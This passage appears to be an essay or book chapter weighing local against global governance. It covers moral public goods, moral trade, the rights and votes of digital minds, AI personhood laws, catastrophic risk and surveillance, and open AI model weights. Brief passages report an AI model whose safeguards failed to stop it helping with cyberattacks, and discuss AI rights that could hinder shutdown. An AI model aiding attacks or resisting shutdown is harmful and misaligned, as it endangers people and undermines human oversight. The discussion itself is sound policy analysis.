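Moral concern can also raise a global question when nobody is doing anything wrong. People may want to end poverty in distant countries or save a species they will never see. These are moral public goods, which many people want for moral reasons but each would rather have others pay for. Milton Friedman noticed that poverty relief invites this kind of free-riding, because anyone distressed by poverty is glad to see it relieved, no matter who pays.

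The term comes from *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020), which imagines a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, so a coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good. But each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together, and so a million times less about any one peasant. A noble who gives away a coin alone values the result at only a hundredth of what it costs them, so nobody gives. If a tax takes a coin from every noble and gives it to the peasants, each noble still loses one coin but the peasants get a thousand. Each noble values that at ten times what it costs them, so they would all vote for the tax.

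Christiano thinks this can justify taxes of perhaps 50 per cent to help the poor, though not 99 per cent. He also applies it to foreign aid, where it creates a problem for localism. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, countries acting separately might send 10 per cent of their redistribution abroad, even though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50 per cent. The figures are illustrative.

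Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) extends the argument to a very rich future in which people decide what to do with distant galaxies. In its model, each person gets utility

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is the person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is their spending on private projects that only they value, such as simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on a good that all of them value a little, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000, and a unit of anything costs $1.

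If each person decides alone, the next dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x) to their utility. A dollar spent on private projects always adds 0.025. The two are equal when √x is 20, so each person spends $400 on basics and puts the other $9,600 into private projects. A dollar spent on the shared good would add only 5 × 10⁻¹², one five-billionth of what a dollar spent on private projects adds, so nobody buys any.

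Now suppose everyone agrees to contribute equally. Each dollar a person contributes is then part of a $10 billion increase in the shared good, which adds 0.05 to their utility. That is twice what a dollar spent on private projects adds, so people spend nothing on them. They spend on basics until the last dollar also adds 0.05, which happens when √x is 10, so each person keeps $100 for basics and gives $9,900.

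| Arrangement | Basics | Private projects | Shared good | Each person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 20 + 240 = 260 |
| Everyone coordinates | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 10 + 495 = 505 |

Everyone nearly doubles their utility by their own standards, without becoming less selfish. The result also requires wealth to be widely spread. Someone who owned all $100 trillion would spend $400 on basics and the rest on private projects, because nobody else could match their contributions to the shared good.

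However, everyone has a reason to break the agreement, because someone who kept their whole $10,000 while everyone else paid would have a utility of about 755. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this. It modelled a contract under which each signatory pays $1 only if at least 90 per cent of people sign. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1 per cent as much as their private projects, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it 0.001 per cent as much, it almost never succeeds, even though success would give each signatory $900 worth of benefit for $1. People might also change their own values to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

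Forethought therefore directly challenges the archipelago. It recommends spreading power widely but avoiding highly fragmented governance, meaning libertarian futures where individuals fully control their own resources, or millions of independent polities that nobody can compel to contribute. It tentatively prefers one government, or a fairly small number, that can tax people for shared goods they vote for.

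Fragmentation does even worse under the model's numbers. Because people value private projects five billion times as much as the shared good, an agreement has to cover more than five billion people before it is worth making. If the world split into three equal blocs, each perfectly organised internally, a dollar would add only about 0.017 through the shared good, and all three would spend nothing on it. But Forethought chose these numbers for illustration, and it finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million more plausible than a few billion. If the ratio were a million, a country of ten million people would find it worthwhile to fund the shared good on its own, but a town of ten thousand would not. How much would be lost through localism therefore depends partly on how selfish future people are, which nobody knows.

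The result also fails for some kinds of preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, and rarely give more when they learn how much good a dollar can do. Coordination makes the shared good cheaper for each giver, but such people would not buy more of it. Other people might want only a limited amount for themselves. A single rich owner of that kind would satisfy their own wants and spend the rest on the shared good. If the same wealth were spread among ten billion such owners, they might all satisfy their own wants first, leaving less for the shared good. In the cases Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on the shared good, though it sometimes made no difference. If people's values had nothing in common, there would be no shared good to fund.

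Even a popular good may not be worth having. Forethought worries that people might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which could be worse than everyone pursuing their own private projects. Taxes also cannot easily exempt people who do not value a good, so some would pay for things that do not benefit them. The argument mostly supports a common power to collect contributions, which is much narrower than a power to forbid whatever the majority dislikes.

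### Moral trade

Communities can sometimes act on their objections without a common authority, through moral trade, an idea the philosopher Toby Ord introduced in 2015. People with different moral views each agree to do something the other cares about, so that both think the world has improved. Prude's offer to read the novel if Lewd does not read it is a small example.

Some governments already engage in moral trade. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes the Amazon Fund, through which Norway pays to compensate Brazilian farmers who leave the rainforest standing. He regards the forest's loss as a moral externality for Norway, which the payments reduce. He also sees moral trade in the labour and environmental standards of modern trade agreements, where richer countries offer access to their markets in return for conduct closer to their own values.

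To find out whether people would accept such bargains, Pelc ran two survey experiments in 2024 with more than 4,300 Americans. In one, 2,244 respondents imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who had $100 for the opposing cause. A friend suggested that both give their money to a charity they liked, such as a children's hospital. 86 per cent accepted when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and 73 per cent accepted when they were the two sides of the abortion debate.

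Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. He ran the second experiment in the last days of the presidential campaign, recruited only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 in total), and replaced the charity with public parks. About 83 per cent still accepted, including 78 per cent of strong partisans and 88 per cent of moderates. Acceptance was almost the same whether the other person was a moderate or a committed opponent.

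In the first experiment, the most common specific worry was that Taylor would not keep the bargain. In the abortion version, 140 of 1,122 people said that the deal would betray their beliefs, compared with 44 of 1,122 in the party version. Respondents who first read that members of Congress trade votes were less willing to accept the deal, although Pelc had expected the opposite. He suspects that the comparison reminded people how much they dislike bargaining over principles. Tomasik similarly notes that offering people money to concede on a sacred value can harden their resistance, though they may concede in return for something equally sacred.

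The money was imaginary, and agreeing to cancel out two donations is much easier than giving up a practice. In 2012, an opinion from US election regulators allowed RePledge, a real platform for such deals, to go ahead, but it ran out of money before it started. It is also uncertain whether trading makes opponents friendlier. In Pelc's early draft the effect was not statistically significant, though the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, is more positive.

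Moral trade works best when the people bargaining are the ones whose interests are at stake. Tomasik supposes that ecologists and animal welfarists have equal chances of winning complete control of the future, which is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Fighting is therefore worth an expected 50 to each side. A compromise that removes the wild animals the ecologists care about least, and keeps some of every species, might be worth 60 to each. But Tomasik concedes that such bargains reflect each side's power, and the animals have none. In another of his examples, campaigners object to a company whose training method makes robots suffer. The legislature lets the company continue when it can show an ethics committee a clear need, and the robots have no part in the negotiations.

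Britain did something similar when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s. Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Such a payment may be worth making if it ends the abuse sooner, but if the sealed community learned that outsiders would pay it to stop, it would have a reason to threaten to start again.

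## Creating and treating digital minds

A community that trades with its neighbours, unlike the sealed one, would face four decisions about digital minds: whether to create them, how to treat them, whether anyone may copy them or send them abroad, and what political standing to give them. Each decision can affect people and minds elsewhere, even though all four look like domestic matters.

### How soon the question may arise

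The philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, with several co-authors, set off much of the current debate with *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They argued that there is a "realistic, non-negligible chance" that some AI systems will soon be moral patients, meaning beings that matter for their own sake. They asked AI companies to acknowledge the issue, find ways to estimate which systems matter, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

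Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median expert gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20 per cent chance that someone will have created one by 2030, and a 65 per cent chance by 2100. Many expected that within a decade of the first one, digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans. The sample probably leans towards people who already took the idea seriously. Those who agreed to be named include David Chalmers and Patrick Butlin, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper. But a separate survey of 582 AI researchers, mentioned in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), also found a median estimate of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade.

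Others think the concern is misplaced. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that even if they were, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, which requires a unified subject that lasts over time. The paper does not rule out artificial consciousness. Because experts disagree this much, communities could reasonably reach different answers.

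### Creating them

Hoel and Aguirre recommend building "qualiaphobic" AI, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. A community could adopt that rule, but only for its own computers. If the aim is a world without digital minds, a single community that makes them can defeat it.

If one community creates digital minds, other communities would have reasons to care. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that software can be copied quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Suppose a community creates a billion minds and then goes bankrupt. Its neighbours, who had no part in the decision to create them, must either pay to keep the minds running or let them stop, which might amount to letting a billion people die.

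Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human can. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. In a shortage, an impartial charity might have to favour the digital minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not distinguish one individual with an unusually strong claim from a crowd of individuals with ordinary ones. Only some moral views let many ordinary claims add up. The crowd matters more for localism, because a community could produce one with a file and enough hardware.

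To explore possible rules, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Society would probably ration permits, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Like the charge in the fuel example, a bond makes the creator bear a cost that would otherwise fall on strangers, while each community can still decide how many minds it wants. But every community would have to enforce the bond, or creators would move to one that didn't.

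### Treating them

If firms keep creating digital workers for as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, wages will fall to the running cost, which Shulman and Bostrom call "machine subsistence". Suppose a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run. One community lets firms work them without a break. Another requires firms to give each worker an hour to itself for every hour it works, so an hour of work there costs $2. Customers who can buy from either will mostly choose the cheaper one. The protective community could put a $1 tariff on each imported hour of work, but that would protect its firms only at home, not in foreign markets. It may drop a rule that it would have kept if its rivals had adopted it too.

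Other protections cost very little. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest storing enough information about the most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later, perhaps using 0.1 per cent of the running budget. They also think it may be practicable to design minds that achieve important goals without suffering, which might make decent treatment cheap too. Competition therefore makes treatment a global question mainly where good treatment is expensive. In those cases Bostrom and Shulman prefer multilateral action, because a conscientious company or country that took on the burden alone might no longer be able to compete.

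AI companies have so far taken inexpensive steps. Anthropic is the clearest example. In August 2025 it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and they make up most of a model. The company calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers described emotion-like representations that influence the model's behaviour, but cautioned that these do not show whether it feels anything. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, by contrast, argued in 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that even seems conscious.

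These policies are voluntary and cover only what the company controls. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot make promises on behalf of everyone who downloads them.

### Why a right to leave does not protect them

Alexander proposed a teacher from UniGov as a safeguard for children who might not know they could leave their community. Digital minds also don't choose the community they are created in, but a teacher would help them less. The daughter in Alexander's story wants to leave because her parents controlled her upbringing but not her innate character. A digital mind's designer may control both, and so could create a mind that never wants to leave.

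Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences. If parents engineered a child to have certain desires, the child might keep deeper dispositions that conflict with them and grow up feeling guilty or thwarted. A digital mind might be more unified and have no such inner conflict, which Shulman and Bostrom offer as a reason to worry less about engineering. For localists it is a reason to worry more, because inner conflict is what leads people to try to leave their communities.

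Forbidding designers to shape what digital minds want would not work, because training a system to do anything means choosing some of its preferences. Bostrom and Shulman do not think designing motives is wrong in general, but they conclude that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard, even for AIs as capable as a human adult. Designers can design AIs to consent, and if there is a market for compliance, one unusually compliant AI can copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass".

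A digital mind that wants to leave its community needs a computer elsewhere and someone to copy its file there. The original stays where it was unless its owner deletes it, so a community could let a mind emigrate and lose nothing. The copy would be free, but the original, which wanted to leave just as much, would still be there. Speed is another obstacle, since Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. If an embassy took a week to process a request, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait of about 19 years.

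A better safeguard would look at how the minds' lives go, whatever the minds report. Bostrom and Shulman think people should try not to create minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds are designed to be glad they exist. They suggest something like child protective services for digital minds. Its inspectors would have to judge what a good life is for a being unlike any human. Communities will disagree about that too, so this safeguard requires more shared judgment about values than a right of exit does.

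### Copies and exports

Anyone who has a model's weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows and send copies abroad like any other large file. A community that forbids cruelty to digital minds therefore protects only the ones that stay there. An owner can avoid the rule by sending a copy to a laxer community, and customs officers will have no physical goods to inspect.

Theft raises harder problems. Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy of digital minds "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". Rescuing a kidnapped person ends the kidnapping, but recovering a stolen file may not end the crime, because the thief may have a thousand other copies. If the police find all of those too, they have a thousand beings with the same memories and no obvious right to delete any of them.

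A thief could also use a stolen copy of a digital mind to harm minds that remain in their own community. The thief can test manipulations on an exact copy until one works, then use it on the original and every other copy. This harm crosses borders directly, so a community that counts digital minds among its citizens has a stake in the laws of every place a stolen file might go.

Even if most communities had strict export controls, one leak would put a digital mind's file out of everyone's control. Common rules would therefore also have to cover the communities that receive such files, for example by requiring them to refuse to run stolen minds. Bostrom and Shulman go further and think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, which would give a common authority a great deal of access.

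They suggest that a digital inspector could make inspection less intrusive. It could examine everything on a private computer, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then delete its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. But better encryption might make some things easier to hide, and the inspector might itself be a mind whose treatment needs inspecting.

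### Votes and other political standing

Suppose twenty communities, each with 10 million people, form a federation in which every member has one vote. Each community has 5 per cent of the votes. One of them then makes a billion copies of a digital mind that shares its outlook. If each copy also gets a vote, that community now has 1.01 billion of the federation's 1.2 billion votes, or 84 per cent.

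Giving each community one vote does not solve the problem if new communities can join. The copies could found a hundred communities of 10 million each, and the bloc would control 101 of the 120 votes, again 84 per cent.

| Rule for counting votes | The copying community's side, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per head | 5% | 84% |
| One vote per community, new ones admitted | 5% | 84% |
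| One vote per community, no new ones | 5% | 5% |
| Creators share their votes with their copies | 5% | 5% |

Closing the list of communities would stop the trick, but dissenters could no longer found a community with a voice of its own, which is much of what the archipelago is meant to offer them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the last rule in the table as one possibility. Under it, the community's 10 million votes would be spread over 1.01 billion members, so each would have about a hundredth of a vote. If the copies are people with interests of their own, such a small vote would give them very little protection.

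If the federation keeps counting each copy as a member, the other nineteen communities have a reason to make copies too. Once each has made a billion, every community is back to 5 per cent of the membership, but the federation has 20.2 billion members and 1 per cent of them are human. Perhaps nobody wanted this outcome, and it would be hard to reverse without deleting minds that may matter morally. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

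Shared funds have the same weakness. If the federation pays $10,000 a year to each of its original 200 million people, it spends $2 trillion. The same money divided among 1.2 billion members comes to about $1,667 each, which may be plenty for a digital mind but too little for a human to live on. One community receives 84 per cent of the fund.

If digital minds count toward the population used to allot seats in a shared legislature, a community can gain seats by creating them, even if it doesn't let them vote. The US Constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, so slaveholding states gained seats from people who could not vote. Each community could decide for itself whether digital minds vote in its local elections, but communities have to decide together how those minds count toward seats in a shared legislature.

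It may also be unclear what counts as one individual. A thousand instances of a model might run for a minute each and pool their results. Hoel and Aguirre think the "swarm-like nature" of frontier systems counts against treating them as persons. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's propositions adapt the spirit of human rights declarations to a world that the concepts in those declarations will not fit.

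Political standing includes rights as well as votes, and a right to continued existence might make a dangerous AI system harder to shut down, which would also concern neighbouring communities. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that US law could reconcile such a right with the ability to shut a system down. They think that even if the law recognised some AIs as natural persons, it could allow a reversible suspension that stores the system's weights and state, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their argument depends on how American courts balance rights, and another community's courts might refuse even a suspension.

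### Letting each community decide whether they matter

Localists can reply that all of this assumes an answer to the unsettled question of whether digital minds matter. Some communities will conclude that they do, and others that they are elaborate tools. If a common authority chose one answer and got it wrong, everyone would share the mistake. Giving moral status to digital minds that feel nothing could waste enormous resources, and Hoel and Aguirre fear that granting rights to AI would disempower humans step by step.

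That is a good reason for caution about political rights, but a weaker reason to leave the treatment of digital minds to each community, because Nozick's filter device would not catch the mistakes. Communities learn from one another's failures when they can see them or when unhappy members leave. A community that wrongly decides its digital workers feel nothing may look like a success, because it will be richer than its neighbours, nobody will leave, and the workers may report that they are content.

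Communities also have an interest in whether digital workers are classed as tools or citizens. A community that sells digital labour gains if it classes the workers as tools, while one that wants more seats in the federation gains if it classes them as citizens. A community with both interests might classify the same workers differently before different bodies.

Communities that disagree about whether digital minds are persons might still accept a minimum rule that forbids some practices because the chance of suffering is high enough. Bostrom and Shulman's list includes such a rule, a ban on creating suffering digital minds for entertainment, which would apply even to the sealed community. If the minds turned out to feel nothing, little would be lost by the ban, but far more would be lost by shortening the working hours of billions of digital workers, so a common rule on hours would need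 stronger evidence. Even a modest treaty can fail over disputes about where life and dignity begin, as happened when governments tried to write one on human cloning at the United Nations.

### What the law already does

Bostrom and Shulman expected no noteworthy regulation in this area until AI came close to being a human-like personal assistant. Four US states have since barred legal personhood for AI, meaning the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which companies have as well as people. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates Idaho's ban to July 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These three laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, software and "any type of machine" from its code's definition of "person", according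 to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

More states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill apparently stalled, since by June its sponsor was talking about bringing back some of his AI proposals in new versions (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

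Many of the sponsors' reasons have little to do with whether AI can suffer. The Kentucky bill would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. The title of Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists other concerns, and the deaths it mentions are linked to AI companions. A state can address all of these problems without taking a view on digital minds.

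A state can deny AI systems legal personhood and still protect them. Animals are not legal persons in these states, but cruelty to them is a crime. Ohio's bill would go further by declaring that no AI system "shall be considered to possess consciousness". A prosecutor who had to prove that a digital mind had suffered might then lose before the court heard any evidence. The Regulatory Review's article objects that none of the laws and bills has an expiry date or a mechanism for scientific review. It recommends requiring legislators to renew such laws after ten years, and points to Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as the science develops. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

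States also disagree about personhood in other cases. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, observes that Idaho and Utah deny AI personhood and have adopted laws declaring embryos to be people.

Delaware is considering a different approach. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, argued in a commentary for Fortune (2026) that giving an autonomous system a legal identity would create a clear target for responsibility and damages. Under their plan, an AI agent could handle the daily operations of an "artificial intelligence company". The company could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. It would have to meet capital requirements and tell its business partners what it was. It could not do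 banking, and the trial would end after 30 months unless legislators extended it.

An AI-run company formed in Delaware could operate in other states, because American states generally let companies formed elsewhere do business with their residents and leave a company's internal management to the law of its home state. Such companies could therefore sell to residents of Tennessee, whose legislature has refused to count AI as a person. Tennessee's law might not prevent this, because the legal person would be the company and not the agent running it. Hoel and Aguirre think the arrangement would give the agent "corporation-type rights in practice". More than a million businesses are already registered in Delaware, so its decision would have much wider effects than Idaho's.

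Supporters of the plan argue, among other things, that without it AI-run business could move offshore or onto anonymous networks that US courts cannot reach, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, as TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported. The plan was still a proposal three weeks later, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

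## Dangerous capabilities and weapons

Nearly all communities want to avoid a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, even if they never agree on whether digital minds matter. A common rule on dangerous capabilities and weapons should therefore be easier to justify than one on almost any other question. These capabilities are also the clearest global example of a weakest-link problem, because a virus that escapes from one community's laboratory can kill people in all the others, however carefully they run their own laboratories.

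### Many small risks

Suppose there are 200 communities, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a worldwide disaster, by accident or on purpose. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes one in a given year is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. That leaves an 18 per cent chance of disaster every year, although each community might reasonably consider itself safe.

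| Yearly chance in each community | Disaster within one year | Disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 at 0.1% | 18% | 86% |
| All 200 at 0.01% | 2% | 18% |
| 190 at 0.01%, ten at 1% | 11% | 70% |
| 190 at zero, ten at 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 190 at 0.01%, ten at 0.1% | 3% | 25% |

If all 200 communities become ten times as careful, their combined yearly risk falls to about 2 per cent. If ten of them instead have a risk of 1 per cent each, the total is about 11 per cent. Even if the other 190 closed every laboratory and reduced their own risk to zero, the total would fall only to about 10 per cent. Getting the ten down to 0.1 per cent each would reduce it far more, although they would still be ten times as dangerous as their neighbours.

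A community that hosts a dangerous laboratory is exposed to the risk too, but this deters it less when the chance of disaster is small. Suppose there are 200 communities and a disaster would cost each of them $1 trillion. A laboratory that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk then costs its own community an average of $1 billion a year and the other 199 communities a total of $199 billion. If the laboratory earns its community $2 billion a year, a community that considers only its own interests will keep it open.

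Localism could make the problem worse, because it encourages people to found new communities. If each of 2,000 communities had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 86 per cent. Splitting a community in two doesn't add risk if the halves only divide its existing laboratories between them, so the relevant number is how many groups could independently cause a disaster.

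### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if causing such a disaster became much easier. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Real bombs need materials that are very hard to produce, and he thinks we were lucky that physics turned out that way.

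His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
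- People and states have the usual wide range of human motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

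He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make | Extremely reliable policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by causing destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance that can restrain states |
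| 2b | Very many people gain by doing slight damage that adds up | Much more severe global warming | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| 0 | People set off a hidden danger without meaning any harm | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before going ahead |

Education and persuasion would do little against the first type. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. It could be anywhere from one to thousands, so he guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

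Bostrom concludes that the world would need much stronger preventive policing to be generally safe from such inventions. As an example, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings as they arrive, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

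The world would also need stronger global governance, partly because some states would refuse to watch their citizens this closely. Bostrom argues that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary safeguards. He calls a state that refuses them because it values privacy "a delinquent member of the international community", and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. This challenges localism, because localists expect each community to settle questions like privacy law for itself.

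Bostrom says he is giving one reason for these powers and has not weighed it against all the others. He admits that surveillance could help despots or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might prevent anyone from trying a better system. The argument supports only narrow powers, to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to prevent catastrophic conflicts between states. But a camera that records someone preparing a weapon can also record everything else they do, so keeping the powers narrow would depend on officials ignoring the rest. Bostrom suggests designing the system so that no one can use it without the consent of several independent bodies.

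Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, gives Covid as an example, saying that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, which nobody has proved, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air.

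Suppose a common authority would cut each community's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, but might itself become a permanent tyranny. If people think the two outcomes equally bad, the authority is worth having as long as its yearly chance of becoming a tyranny is below about 16 per cent. If each community's risk started at only 0.001 per cent and the authority made it ten times smaller, that limit would fall to about 0.18 per cent. The case for the authority therefore depends on how dangerous technology becomes and how likely a world government is to become a tyranny, and there has never been a world government to learn from.

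### How much surveillance to accept

Even if everyone agreed about the danger, they would still have to decide how many mistakes the police may make. Suppose a monitoring system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Among 8 billion people, it would flag about 8 million innocent people and at most 8,000 real plotters, or at least a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. A system that caught all 8,000 plotters would reach that ratio if it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, and it would still imprison 800,000 innocent people. Some communities would accept this and others would find it monstrous, even if they agreed on the estimates.

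A minimum rule could leave some of this choice local by limiting how much risk a community may create and letting the community decide how to stay under the limit. A community without advanced laboratories might need no cameras, while another might keep its laboratories and watch everyone who works in them.

But nobody could enforce such a rule by waiting for disasters. A community with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one each year would go a thousand years, on average, before it did. Even at 1 per cent a year, a community has about a 90 per cent chance of causing none in a decade. Inspectors would have to judge safety from a community's methods, and the rule would probably soon specify laboratories, staff checks and cameras after all. The inspectors would also have to agree on how dangerous each method was, and communities would have reasons to dispute any estimate that cost them money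 or reduced their privacy.

### Who may hold a capability

Enforcing a ban on a weapon requires someone with enough power to stop those who break it. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and might keep some itself, in case a state secretly rebuilt its own. He also notes that a single dominant superpower would satisfy his hypothesis if it could impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency. Communities that feared nuclear war equally might still disagree strongly about which of these arrangements they could live under.

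Some people would rather nobody had a dangerous technology than have one group control it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin reports polls asking whether people would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay. Large majorities chose the delay on all three platforms he used and for each of the three possible monopolists he named. The people who answer Buterin's polls probably distrust central power more than most, but the result suggests that giving control to one trusted group isn't a neutral compromise.

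In December 2026, news of discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, raised the same question. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. The companies defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs".

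The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had made a similar argument the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports delaying the disclosure of dangerous discoveries while people assess them and repair their systems. She distinguishes this from slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her point about borders doesn't depend on it.

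The officials and the companies agreed that people should replace the weak cryptography quickly. That left open who should be allowed to look for more weaknesses in the meantime, and who should know about them. People in every country use the same cryptography, but most of them had no say in what two American companies and one government would keep secret.

Secrecy also makes a common rule hard to justify to the people it binds. In Bostrom's imaginary history, the physicist who discovers the easy bomb wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the dangerous idea. A common authority that restricted research would have the same difficulty, and communities would have to obey it without being able to check its reasons.

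### Openness and its benefits

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an AI model that it planned to release with open weights, so that anyone with suitable computers could run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot first removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without these precautions.

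Moonshot appears to have taken the risk seriously. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Leaving material out of training is harder to undo than telling a finished model to refuse. Still, K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor on the company's test, and someone with the weights could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. Once the weights have spread, the company cannot recall them or monitor their use.

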